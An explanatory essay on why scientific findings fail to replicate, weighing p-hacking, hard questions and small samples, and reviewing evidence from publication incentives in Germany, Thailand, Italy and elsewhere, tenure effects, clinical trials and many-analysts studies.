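For the robustness test, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and asked at least five analysts to examine each claim, using the original data but their own methods. According to *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 34% of the new analyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, which is less than one point on an IQ scale. The share rose to 57% when the margin was widened to 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive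 result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

These results put some limit on how common p-hacking could have been. If most of the original authors had searched through dozens of analyses for the only one that supported their claim, independent analysts would have agreed with them much less often. But the analysts used data that the original authors had already collected and prepared, so they couldn't see whether a team had stopped recruiting once the result was significant or had left out a questionnaire that showed no effect. They also tested only claims that the original authors had chosen to report.

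The three tests did not use the same set of papers, so subtracting one success rate from another does not show how many findings fail for each reason. Abatayo and colleagues combined the evidence from across SCORE and found that the measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that reproduces exactly is not much more likely to replicate.

### How different causes produce the same replication rate

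Suppose for simplicity that the findings that replicate are the true ones, so about half of significant findings are true. The field in the earlier example tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and with 50% power it detects 100 of the true effects. If p-hacking raises the effective false-positive rate to 13%, the field also gets 104 false positives from the 800 false hypotheses, so 100 of its 204 significant findings, or 49%, are true.

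In another field nobody p-hacks, but the questions are harder and only 90 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. With the same power, its studies detect 45 true effects and produce about 45 false positives (5% of the other 910), so half of its findings are again true. A third field has 200 true hypotheses and no p-hacking, but its studies are so small that power is only 20%. They detect 40 true effects and produce 40 false positives.

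| | P-hacking | Hard questions | Small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that are true | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Power | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Effective false-positive rate | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| **Significant findings that are true** | **49%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Tests that are significant, counting unpublished ones | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| Findings that would be true if everyone kept to a planned analysis | 71% | 50% | 50% |
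| Average fall in a real effect when replicated | 29% | 29% | 56% |

A replication project measures only the row in bold, so even a perfect one couldn't tell these fields apart. The last three rows show what could. (They assume that p-hacking produces false positives but doesn't help real effects to reach significance.)

A complete list of the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would identify the p-hacking field, because 20% of its tests are significant, compared with 9% or 8% in the other fields. Such lists are rare, but some exist, for example in programmes that run survey experiments for many different teams. Replicating a random selection from the list, including null results, would be better still because it would measure the share of true hypotheses directly. About twice as many replications would succeed in the p-hacking field as in the one with hard questions.

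If researchers had also recorded how they meant to analyse their data, rerunning only the planned analyses would eliminate 64 of the 204 findings in the p-hacking field and none in the other two. In the robustness results, 24% of the new analyses found no clear effect, but this figure doesn't measure p-hacking, because honest findings can fail in the same way. The p-value of a correctly planned result may well rise from 0.04 to above 0.05 when another analyst adjusts for age.

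The amount by which real effects shrink on replication indicates whether the original samples were too small. When power is low, an estimate reaches significance only if chance makes it much larger than the true effect, so real effects shrink by more than half on replication. At 50% power they shrink by 29%. This test works only for effects known to be real, because false ones shrink to nothing in every field.

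The causes can occur together. If 13% of the hypotheses a field tests are true, its false-positive rate is 8%, and its studies have 50% power, then about half of its findings are true in this case too.

### Does the replication rate show gaming?

The strongest argument that hard questions alone don't explain the failed replications comes from two of SCORE's figures. If researchers ran one honest test of each hypothesis and reported all the results, 89.6% of tests could be significant only if at least 89% of the hypotheses were true. About 99% of the significant findings would then be true. High-powered replications should have confirmed nearly all of them, but only about half succeeded. Changed circumstances could explain this gap only if about half of all real effects had vanished or greatly weakened within a few years. It is much more likely that researchers left out null results, turned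 them into significant ones, or did both.

Hard questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they are probably part of it. "It's hard at the frontier of knowledge," Nosek told The New York Times. Tyner and colleagues also argue that nobody knows the best replication rate, since a field that takes risks on unlikely ideas will have many false leads and an occasional large success. In their view, the problem is overconfidence in published findings. This defence works for a laboratory deciding what to try next, but is less help to a government that has already built a school programme on a finding with an even chance of failing to replicate.

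Research on depression shows how unlikely hypotheses could produce dozens of false positives without any p-hacking. Nosek and Errington cite a large review that tested 18 proposed links between particular genes and depression and found no support for any of them. More than 1,000 articles had studied these links. If each article had contained one honest test of a nonexistent effect, about 50 would still have reported a significant result. That could have been enough to keep the field going, especially if the other 950 attracted less attention.

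There is also some evidence that small samples play a role. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those that used existing datasets. Replications in education and sociology relied mostly on existing data, and in the pairs of studies that van Aert and colleagues analysed, the median original sample was 9,189 people in education and 813 in sociology. Replications in psychology and business mostly needed new data, and the median original samples there were 107 and about 156. Effects therefore shrank most where samples were small, as we would expect if results were selected for significance. P-hacking would leave a similar pattern, though, because even a p-hacked correlation can be tiny in a sample of 9,000. Replications also succeeded at almost the same rate with new data (48%) as with existing data (51%).

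Researchers can often tell which findings will fail. According to the Center for Open Science, two methods of collecting people's forecasts predicted the outcomes of SCORE replications with 76% and 78% accuracy. The forecasters may have been recognising implausible hypotheses, small samples or p-values suspiciously close to 0.05, so their accuracy is consistent with every column of the table. It does suggest that journals could have been more sceptical with the information they already had.

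Comparisons between replication projects give little evidence that competition for prestigious journals is the main cause of failed replications. In *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, Villaseñor and Nax (2026) compared 31 projects and found no clear link between replication rates and journal impact, and no overall trend over time. But comparing whole projects is imprecise, since each one covers many papers and chooses its own criteria. Villaseñor and Nax also found signs that projects were more likely to report one common measure of success when it gave an extreme figure. If so, some replicators may be selecting their results much as the original researchers did.

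Selective reporting on a large scale is close to certain in the existing literature. Clusters of p-values just below 0.05, like those Brodeur and colleagues found in economics, show that p-hacking also contributes to failed replications, but nobody can say how much of the failure rate it explains. Neither practice is necessarily gaming. A researcher might shelve a null result because it won't help her promotion, which is gaming, or because she thinks the experiment went wrong, which isn't. Either motive leaves the same gap in the literature, so a replication team working from published papers would get the same success rate.

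## What happens to research when the reward changes

Changes in the reward can help reveal researchers' motives, which replication rates don't show. Since the 1990s, several governments have changed how they reward papers or citations. The best evidence comes from comparing the researchers affected with similar ones who were not.

### Why paying for volume can reduce care

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. Suppose a researcher divides 10 units of effort between volume (v), writing more papers, and care (c), checking them. Her university pays w for each unit of volume and nothing for care. She also enjoys careful work, though each extra unit pleases her less, so she chooses v and c to maximise w·v + 6√c.

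She adds care until one more unit of it would be worth less to her than a unit of volume. Another unit of care is worth 3/√c and a unit of volume is worth w, so she stops when 3/√c = w, which gives c = 9/w².

| Reward for volume (w) | Care (c) | Volume (v) | Value to science (v × √c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

She enjoys careful work just as much in every row, but when the reward is higher, she gives up more of it by working carefully. The last column shows the benefit to science, assumed to be the volume multiplied by the square root of the care. Under that assumption, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 helps a lot, because she was putting too much care into too few papers, but raising it to 3 does harm. The model therefore doesn't imply that universities should never pay for papers.

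Rewarding quality as well may not solve the problem. *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation* (Ytsma, 2022) extends the model to an employer who measures both quantity and quality, but quality less precisely. In the model, effort on quantity makes effort on quality harder, to a degree d between 0 and 1. Effort on quality falls below its level under flat pay whenever its reward is less than d times the reward for quantity. If d is 0.5 and a unit of effort on quantity earns €1,000, a unit of effort on quality has to earn at least €500 to prevent a fall.

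Employers have a reason to set the reward for quality too low. A bonus based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and professors who dislike risk will want extra pay to accept it. Career prospects can have the same effect without any bonus, because a hiring committee that can't judge quality well gives more weight to the publication count. But total effort isn't fixed in Ytsma's version, so quality can improve if professors don't mind risk much, and only data can settle whether it does.

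### German performance pay

German professors used to be paid on a scale that rose with age. From January 2005, every new appointment came with a flat basic salary and the chance of bonuses that could more than double it. In 2006, 77% of professors on the new scheme received a bonus, compared with an estimated 16.5% under the old one.

Ytsma compared 2,844 academics who started their first permanent professorship between 2005 and 2007 with 3,197 who started theirs between 2002 and 2004. Parliament passed the law in February 2002, so the later appointees had several years to build a record that would earn them more. Ytsma compared how the two groups' output changed after the announcement, adjusting for how far each person was from getting a permanent post.

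The later appointees' publications rose by 18.3% relative to the earlier appointees', or almost one extra paper every three years. The average impact factor of the journals they published in fell by 9%. Citations per paper fell by about 10%, though that estimate is less certain. The additional papers were of low to medium quality, judged by citations and impact factors, and the number of top-quality papers did not increase.

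A lower average impact factor doesn't prove that anyone took less care. The number of papers rose by 18.3%, and total output weighted by impact factor rose by 14.2%. If the papers these academics would have written anyway had the same average impact factor as before, the extra ones averaged about 78% of it (14.2 divided by 18.3). Under Jonker and Mauw's definition, the extra papers would count as gaming if the reward prompted them, but a sound, unremarkable paper does little harm.

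The results are more worrying when academics are split by ability, which Ytsma measured by their output before the announcement. Those below the median published 24% more and those in the top tenth 22% more, with no sign that either group's work got worse. But academics ranked between the top 10% and the top 30% wrote 25% to 32% fewer papers that reached the top tenth for citations. This looks like the loss of care in the model, but they didn't publish significantly more papers, so it isn't obvious where their effort went.

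Ytsma also looked for simple ways of inflating a publication list. Papers did not get significantly shorter, which counts against the crudest kind of salami slicing, and the number of co-authors did not rise, which counts against gift authorship. Ytsma did find more papers whose abstracts closely resembled earlier work in the same field. This could come from splitting one study into several papers, but also from routine follow-up research.

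Career prospects seem to have mattered more than on-the-job bonuses. Output began to rise after the new scheme was announced but before anyone was on it, and it did not rise further once the later appointees could earn those bonuses. Up to 2008, about three-quarters of the bonus money went to attracting or keeping professors, so professors got the main reward for a long publication list when they negotiated a contract.

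The reform also affected who chose performance pay. Professors already in permanent posts could keep the old scale or switch by changing jobs or renegotiating. Productive professors get more job offers under any system, so Ytsma used professors already on performance pay as a comparison. A one-standard-deviation increase in productivity raised the rate of contract changes by 11% to 20% more among professors for whom a change meant switching schemes. A university with many professors on the new scheme could therefore publish more even if nobody had changed how they worked. The 18.3% estimate largely avoids this problem because the date of appointment determined the scheme.

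The main weakness is the comparison group. The earlier appointees could switch to performance pay later, which probably makes the estimate too low. They were also closer to getting a permanent post when the reform was announced, so the result depends on Ytsma's adjustment for career stage. Ytsma compared two groups appointed before the reform, in 2001–2002 and 2003–2004, and found no significant difference. The professors may have given up leisure, consulting or teaching to write more, but the study doesn't show what they gave up.

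### Cash bonuses and submissions to *Science*

A cash bonus for publishing in a famous journal can make it worthwhile to submit a paper that is very likely to be rejected. If the paper has a 2% chance of acceptance and the bonus is $30,000, submitting it is worth $600 on average, which may justify the effort of reformatting it. The journal's editors bear most of the burden of these submissions.

The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, describes a 2011 study of this effect by Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan. They compared submissions to *Science* from 2000 to 2009 across countries that had introduced different kinds of reward, adjusting for time and national research funding.

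| Kind of reward | Change in submissions | Change in publications |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for the author (China, South Korea, Turkey) | +46% | No significant change |
| Funding for the department (such as the UK's national assessment) | +24% | No significant change |
| Promotion, tenure or higher salary | +12% | +34% |

The bonuses seem to have increased submissions to *Science* but not acceptances. Career rewards worked much better, perhaps because researchers who expect to benefit for decades have a reason to do better work, while a one-off payment mainly encourages submitting existing work.

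But the countries differed in much more than their rewards. One reader of the blog argued that pressure on scientists might explain both the bonuses and the weak submissions. The study also covers only one journal, which rejects most papers. A bonus could have a different effect at an ordinary journal, where a modest paper has a good chance of being accepted.

### Thailand and the top-quartile boundary

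A reward that jumps at a threshold should produce a more specific pattern. At Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, a paper in a Q1 journal qualifies for up to 500,000 baht (about $15,000) in support, compared with 300,000 baht for Q2. A journal at the 76th percentile of its field ranks barely higher than one at the 74th, but only the first is in Q1. If authors respond to the payment, an unusual number of papers should appear in journals just above the 75th percentile.

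Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?*, looked for this pattern using bunching, a method economists developed to study taxes. When a tax rises sharply at a certain income, people who can adjust their earnings tend to cluster just below that income. Powdthavee counted Thai papers by their journal's percentile and fitted a smooth curve to the counts between the 60th and 90th percentiles, leaving out the five points on either side of the boundary. The curve estimates how many papers would appear just above the boundary if it had no special appeal, and any papers beyond that number are the excess.

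The data covered 149,402 papers from 2016 to 2025. Thai universities already rewarded publications, but in 2019 the government merged its higher education and research agencies into one ministry and put more emphasis on internationally visible research. Powdthavee found no significant excess above the Q1 boundary before 2020 and about 1,575 excess papers from 2020 to 2025. Singapore, which doesn't organise rewards around quartiles, had no excess in either period.

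The number of papers just above the boundary is about 18% higher than expected, rather than the 92% Powdthavee reports. The 1,575 extra papers make up 15.6% of those between the 75th and 80th percentiles, which implies a total of about 10,100 where the curve predicted 8,500. The 92% seems to come from dividing the excess across all five percentile points by the number of papers expected at just one of them.

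Malaysia is the biggest problem for the claim that the 2019 reform was responsible. It went from a shortfall above the boundary to an excess at the same time as Thailand, and its swing was larger, although it had no comparable reform. Powdthavee suggests that Malaysian publication targets had been gaining influence for years. That may be true, but then Thai incentives could have been growing gradually too. Alternatively, a few very large journals, more popular in Thailand and Malaysia than in Singapore, may have happened to rank just above the boundary after 2019.

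The shortfalls also cast doubt on the method. Nobody has a reason to avoid the bottom of Q1, yet Powdthavee found significantly too few papers there for Singapore in both periods and for Malaysia before 2020. These shortfalls must come from a poorly fitted curve or from where large journals happened to rank. In the method's own units, Singapore's shortfalls are more than half the size of the Thai excess, and Malaysia's is nearly as large. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the published margins of error.

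Powdthavee also departed from the preregistered plan to rank journals using the study's own sample. Those ranks often disagreed with the official quartiles, so the final analysis used the official ones. This makes sense because universities pay according to official quartiles, but Powdthavee made the change after obtaining the data. The study also doesn't include submissions, so it can't separate authors' choices from editors' decisions.

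Changes in journal rankings provide better evidence that authors follow the reward, since a journal's rank changes while the journal stays much the same. Powdthavee cites a study by Śpiewanowski and Talavera, who found that UK economists published less in journals that an influential list downgraded in 2015 and more in those it upgraded. Sun and colleagues found that publications also fell substantially in journals that a Chinese ranking downgraded. But the rankers may have had good reasons for the downgrades, so some authors might have left those journals anyway.

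### Italy's citation thresholds

A 2010 law changed the reward for citations in Italy by requiring a national qualification for anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor. In the sciences, candidates have to pass thresholds on at least two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post. Self-citations count, so candidates can raise two of the three measures by citing themselves.

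In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) measured a country's "inwardness", the percentage of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. They used this measure because counting self-citations would miss colleagues who cite one another. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 250 come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 25%. Some inwardness is normal, and large countries have more of it because they publish more of the papers that could cite their work, so Baccini and colleagues looked for an unusual increase.

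Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven wealthy countries. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, they report that Italy followed a similar trend to the others until 2009. Its inwardness rose by 8.3 percentage points between 2008 and 2016, over 4 points more than the G10 average, and it had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields. For a country that would otherwise get a quarter of its citations from home, a 4-point rise would require about 23% more domestic citations if foreign citations stayed the same.

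International collaboration could raise inwardness without any gaming. When a French paper cites a paper by Italian and French authors, the citation counts as domestic for Italy because the two papers share a country. But Italy had no unusual increase in collaboration. Italian scientists might also have turned to topics of mainly national interest, and Baccini and colleagues can't rule this out. But it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen in most fields soon after the law changed.

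Italy diverged from the other countries around 2010, but the government didn't publish the qualification rules until June 2012. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) predicts that any gaming would appear only in papers published from 2013. The divergence probably appears early because Baccini and colleagues dated citations by the cited paper's publication date, so a paper from 2010 could still collect strategic citations in 2014. Their graph therefore can't show exactly when the behaviour began.

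The greatest weakness of national totals is that they don't show who was responsible. Baccini and colleagues cite some evidence on this from Seeber and colleagues, who found that in four research areas, scientists who needed to meet the thresholds significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Full professors are an imperfect comparison group because those who want to sit on the assessment committees also have to meet citation thresholds.

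*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* found that Italy was still the only G10 country with an anomalous self-citation trend. Colombia, which ties professors' salaries to research output, began measuring citations in 2009, but the evidence that its scholars trade citations is only anecdotal.

### Australia and China

In the 1990s Australia began distributing some university funding based on publication counts. The bibliometrics researcher Linda Butler argued in 2003 that academics had responded by publishing more, especially in journals with little citation impact, and that the impact of Australian research had declined. Her conclusions have been widely debated, as Baccini and colleagues mention. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalysed the case using a longer data series and concluded that quality had improved along with output.

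The German results show how such a dispute can arise. When researchers add ordinary papers to a stable body of good ones, total impact rises while average impact falls, so the conclusion can depend on the measure. Comparisons between Australia and other countries also reflect everything else that changed in Australian universities during those years. The Australian case is therefore weak evidence that paying for publications lowers quality, although critics of metrics often rely on it.

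China made the opposite change in February 2020, when government ministries told universities and research institutes to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on counts of indexed papers. The effect is hard to isolate because the change coincided with the start of the pandemic, which disrupted research and publishing everywhere. Universities can also stop paying bonuses but still promote people for the same papers, and the German evidence suggests that promotion is the stronger incentive.

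The slight fall in flagged cancer papers after 2022 could be a delayed response to these restrictions, since papers take time to appear, but Scancar and colleagues offer other explanations that also fit. A useful test would compare Chinese institutions that really changed their promotion rules with those that only ended the bonuses.

### How competition could reduce manipulation

Most of these reforms made a good publication record more valuable. Competition for jobs instead lowers the chance that a given record will be enough to get one. Felgenhauer (2024) argues in *Competition for publication-based rewards* that competition can therefore reduce fraud.

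Suppose a job is worth 100 to a researcher, who needs one publication to be considered. Running a real experiment subtracts 10 from her gain and gives a publishable result half the time. Faking a result subtracts 40, including the risk of exposure, and always works. If she is the only candidate, the experiment is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, and faking is worth 100 − 40, or 60, so she fakes. Now suppose a rival is certain to publish too, and the university picks one of the published candidates at random. Her chance of getting the job after publishing falls to 50%. The experiment is now worth 15 and faking only 10, so she runs the experiment.

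Faking loses more of its value because its advantage is that it guarantees publication, and a publication no longer guarantees the job. In Felgenhauer's full model, a researcher can also repeat experiments privately until one works and report only that one, which is much like p-hacking. Competition makes her give up sooner because each further attempt has a smaller expected reward.

The conclusion reverses if the job is valuable enough. If the job were worth 150, faking would be worth 35 even with the rival, compared with 27.5 for the experiment. Felgenhauer gives the example of a pandemic in which universities hire fewer people but jobs elsewhere also disappear, so an academic post is both harder to get and worth more.

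A bigger limitation is that one publication is as good as ten in this model, while many committees prefer the longer list. Suppose both candidates already have one paper, and a second would guarantee her the job. Faking it would raise her chance from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 against a loss of 40. Without a rival, the second paper would be worth nothing. So competition discourages faking when publications are only a minimum requirement, but can encourage it when committees rank people by them. Italy's thresholds fall between these two cases, because the agency recalculates them for each round and colleagues' citations can push them up.

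We can't tell from the national reforms how often Felgenhauer's argument applies, because they changed the reward for publishing without isolating the effect of the number of rivals. They do show that "career pressure" covers both the value of success and the difficulty of achieving it, which may work in opposite directions.

### Which gaming behaviours follow the reward

The evidence that changing rewards changes behaviour is strongest for writing more papers of ordinary quality. In Germany, people at similar career stages came under different pay schemes depending on when they were appointed, and their output diverged after the announcement. The Italian evidence is nearly as persuasive for self-citation and citation among colleagues, because the national trend is consistent with the behaviour of scientists who needed to qualify. Official rankings also affect where authors publish, though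 the Thai data alone would be weak evidence for this. Businesses that sell authorship respond too, as ARDA did when it replaced journals that Scopus had dropped.

None of these studies checked whether the published findings were true, so they provide no comparable evidence on p-hacking or fabricated data. Both practices could have increased in Germany without noticeably affecting the number of papers, their length or their citations. A government that stops rewarding volume can expect fewer routine papers, but these reforms give it little basis for predicting whether a larger share of the remaining findings would be true.

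## Whether researchers with little at stake make the same errors

If career pressure causes false findings, researchers who gain little from a significant result should produce fewer of them. Professors with permanent posts are the obvious group to check. Two others are companies, which can lose money by believing their own false positives, and volunteers who analyse someone else's data. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of career pressure, because the groups differ from other researchers in more than what they have at stake.

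### Before and after tenure

In the United States, a new professor usually has a fixed period to earn tenure, a permanent post, and has to leave if the university refuses it. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, output rose steeply and peaked in the year before tenure. It then fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed close to its peak in the other ten disciplines.

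The peak came at about the same time relative to tenure whether people received it six years after their doctorate or fourteen, so age can't explain it. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who moved to Europe or joined government laboratories had no such break in their output. The approaching tenure decision probably does make people publish more, though universities may also tend to promote people just after a productive spell, which would produce some of the same pattern. Individual careers also vary a great deal. According to *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), only about a fifth of computer science faculty resemble the average.

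In ten disciplines, output didn't fall after tenure, though it should have if pressure were the only reason to publish. Most of these disciplines rely on laboratories, whose heads publish with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Tenure removes the professor's own stake in a paper, but these junior colleagues still need papers, and grants still have to be renewed.

Tripodi and colleagues found that after tenure, a smaller share of researchers' papers reached the top 5% for citations in their field and year, and the number of such papers generally fell too. More papers combined earlier work in unusual ways, which was the team's measure of novelty. Tripodi told Physics World (2025) that the tenure track encourages people to "avoid projects that are more likely to fail". That fits the results, but novelty rose gradually, without a sharp break at tenure, and the team doesn't claim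 that tenure caused the change.

Some of the fall in highly cited papers after tenure may occur because tenure decisions favour people who were lucky beforehand. Suppose 100 equally able candidates each have a 40% chance of writing a highly cited paper before the decision and the same chance afterwards. If the university promotes the 40 who succeed, only about 16 of them will write another after tenure, even though nobody works any differently. Real committees consider much more than this, so the effect would be smaller. The comparison groups can't rule it out, because their members didn't have to pass a similar test halfway through the period.

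The study counted papers and citations, not errors, so it can't show whether tenured professors p-hack less. Comparing how often their findings replicate wouldn't show this either. If tenured professors test riskier ideas, they could p-hack less and still have more findings that fail to replicate, as in the earlier example of a field with hard questions.

### Tests of the pressure-to-publish hypothesis

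Daniele Fanelli, who studies research integrity, has tested several times whether pressure to publish leads to biased or fraudulent research. His first result, in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (Fanelli, 2010), supported the idea. He recorded whether each of 1,316 papers by US-based authors reported support for its hypothesis. Authors in states that produced more papers per academic were more likely to report a positive result.

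The evidence was fairly weak. The p-value was 0.043, and the estimated effect ranged from almost nothing to a fifteenfold increase in the odds for each extra paper per academic. Adjusting for research spending lowered the p-value to 0.005. Choosing which adjustments to make can produce a false positive, but Fanelli found similar results with other adjustments and with data from other years.

A bigger problem is that productive states may have better universities, whose researchers choose better hypotheses. Fanelli replied that ability couldn't explain success rates as high as those in Michigan, where at least 95% of 54 papers supported their hypothesis. Nobody is right that often, so null results are probably missing, but the high rate isn't good evidence that pressure removed them.

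Fanelli's later studies used better designs and mostly went against the hypothesis. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, compared 611 retracted papers with other papers from the same journal issues. They also examined 2,226 corrected papers, on the assumption that correcting honest mistakes shows integrity.

Retractions depend on somebody noticing a problem and a journal acting on it. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) therefore used a sample that didn't rely on complaints. Three of the researchers had inspected the images in 8,138 papers from *PLOS ONE* and found problematic duplicates in 346. In 83 of these, the same image simply appeared twice, which could easily be an accident, while in the other 263 someone had moved, rotated or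 altered the image. The team registered its analysis in advance and compared each paper with two others published at about the same time.

Neither study examined p-hacking. *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis, 2017) comes closest. It used more than 3,000 meta-analyses to see which studies reported larger effects than others on the same question.

| What the study measured | Highly productive authors | Early-career authors | Cash or other individual rewards, by country |
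|---|---|---|---|
| Retractions (2015) | Lower risk | Higher risk | Higher risk with cash, in one of two main analyses |
| Moved or altered images (2018) | No clear link overall | Conflicting reports | Higher risk with cash |
| Exaggerated effects (2017) | Little sign of a link | Higher risk | No link found |

In the first two studies, the risk was no higher, and sometimes lower, in countries where publications decide careers (such as the United States and Germany) or university funding (such as Britain and Australia). The reports in the table conflict because Fanelli and colleagues, in the image study, describe the risk for authors with short careers as lower in their results but higher in their discussion. "Lower" is probably a slip, since they also call the finding consistent with the prediction that junior researchers are more at risk.

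These results are strong evidence against the idea that publishing a lot is a sign of dishonesty, but weaker evidence against the idea that career pressure causes fraud, because an author's output measures success as well as pressure. A professor with 200 papers may be under little pressure, while a postdoctoral researcher with three papers and six months left on a contract is under a great deal. If desperation causes fraud, we should expect more retractions among unproductive authors, as Fanelli and colleagues found in 2015. We might also expect low output to matter most early in a career, but they found no significant evidence of that.

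Junior researchers may also be at higher risk because they have had less training, and so make more mistakes, and because they have less reputation to lose. Fanelli and colleagues add that junior researchers may be less able to defend themselves against an accusation. That could explain more retractions but not more exaggerated effects, since the 2017 study did not depend on accusations.

The results for cash are also hard to interpret, because the group includes only China, South Korea and Turkey. In the image study, papers with a first author from China had about three times the odds of containing a moved or altered image as American papers did. Papers from India, which isn't in the cash group, had nearly five times the American odds. Something other than cash must therefore raise the risk in some countries, and it could also raise the risk in China.

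One result from the image study does support the pressure hypothesis. When Fanelli and colleagues looked only at the European Union's older members and wealthy English-speaking countries, early-career and highly productive first authors were at higher risk. This may be the better test, because comparing similar countries removes some of the differences between national systems. But it was one of many secondary analyses, and the team warns that the result could be a false positive.

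### Companies with money at stake

Drug trials make it possible to compare academics with companies, which stand to gain far more from a significant result. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analysed 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Phase II trials test a drug on a fairly small group of patients, and phase III trials test it on a larger group. American regulators rely mainly on phase III trials when deciding whether to approve a drug.

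Adda and colleagues found no cluster of p-values just below 0.05, the usual sign of p-hacking, in trials run by academics or companies. If sponsors instead withheld nonsignificant results, the number of reported results should jump at 0.05 and stay high throughout the significant range. Only phase III trials run by smaller companies had a statistically significant jump.

Adda and colleagues also compared phase II trials with phase III trials. Among universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, about 35% of results were significant in each phase. Among companies, the share rose from 46% in phase II to 71% in phase III.

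A company could get such an increase honestly by dropping drugs that do badly in phase II. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs succeed in phase II, and the company continues with 20 of them but only 10 of the other 60. Two-thirds of its phase III trials will then succeed, even if every drug performs as it did in phase II. To see how much of the increase this explains, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition.

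| Companies | Rise in significant results from phase II to III | Part that dropping weak drugs doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points (could be chance) |
| Smaller | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

Larger phase III samples make real effects easier to detect, which could explain some of the otherwise unexplained rise, but this should have helped the largest companies as well. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. The irregularities also appeared mainly in the trials' primary outcomes, which matter most for approval. These findings are some of the best evidence that higher stakes lead to more selective reporting, although the stakes here are a company's profits, not a scientist's job.

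Academics who run trials also have careers at stake, yet their registered results showed none of these signs. Their phase III sample was about half the size of either company group's, so a modest jump at the threshold could have gone undetected. Still, the contrast with the clusters of p-values in economics journals suggests that career pressure doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Journals help decide which results readers see, while a registry can include results that no journal has selected. The registry data don't rule out selective publication by academics, though, because a researcher can report a null result there and never write the paper.

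Companies also run experiments on their own websites, such as showing visitors two versions of a page to see which sells more. They don't need to publish the results, and a false positive only leads them to adopt a change that doesn't help. Ron Berman and colleagues nevertheless found that people running these experiments tended to stop them once a result reached significance. Alex Miller and Kartik Hosanagar found no evidence of p-hacking in another collection of company experiments.

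Early stopping can therefore happen without journals or academic careers, though it doesn't always. It may be a sensible business decision, because if two versions of a page cost the same to run, choosing one that is no better does little harm, and waiting for more data delays the next test. But an employee who gets credit for successful tests has a personal stake, so these experiments aren't free of career pressure.

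### Same data, different answers

In many-analysts studies, several teams answer the same question with the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't, although no team had anything to gain from a significant result.

*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) describes a larger project in finance, whose results Menkveld and others had published earlier. The organizers gave 164 teams data on 720 million trades in European stock index futures and asked them to test six hypotheses. One was that the share of trading done for clients, rather than on firms' own account, had not changed over time. The organizers called the variation between teams' answers "nonstandard error", to distinguish it from standard error,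 which reflects chance differences between samples.

Even one of the simpler questions, about clients' share, left room for disagreement. Teams had to decide whether to calculate the share daily or over some other period, whether to exclude the market's opening and closing, and how to treat extreme values. They also had to decide what "change over time" meant. Some fitted a straight line to the figures, while others averaged the period-to-period percentage changes.

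That last choice can affect the answer by itself. Suppose the clients' share is 50% in the first year, 40% in the second and 50% again in the third. A straight line through the three figures is flat, so the share hasn't changed. But the first change is a fall of 20% and the second a rise of 25%, which gives an average rise of 2.5% a year. Neither team has made an arithmetical mistake, and neither needs a motive. (Huang and colleagues found that AI models given the same task varied less than people.)

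Such variation becomes a problem when someone can choose among the analyses after seeing the results. Suppose one researcher had run all 29 football analyses herself. If a journal wanted a significant result, she could have reported any of the 20 that found one. If a football league had paid for the study and hoped to hear that its referees were fair, she could have reported any of the other nine. The range of answers comes from the data and the methods, and the reward influences which answer readers see. Removing the reward would make her choice less one-sided, but another researcher could still honestly reach a different conclusion.

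The example probably exaggerates how much choice one researcher has, because 29 teams think of more methods than one person would. In the robustness test described earlier, independent analysts agreed with the original paper's conclusion 74% of the time. We also can't tell from the disagreements who is wrong, since nobody knows the true answer to most of these questions.

### Motives and habits that remain without career pressure

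Tenured professors may behave like their junior colleagues because they were selected and trained under the same pressure. Universities grant tenure partly for publications, so researchers whose methods produced few significant results may have left before getting it. The rest learned to do research while competing for jobs and may keep running small studies or trying several analyses out of habit. So if tenured and untenured researchers turned out to p-hack equally often, career pressure could still be a cause, because removing it late in a career may not undo its effects.

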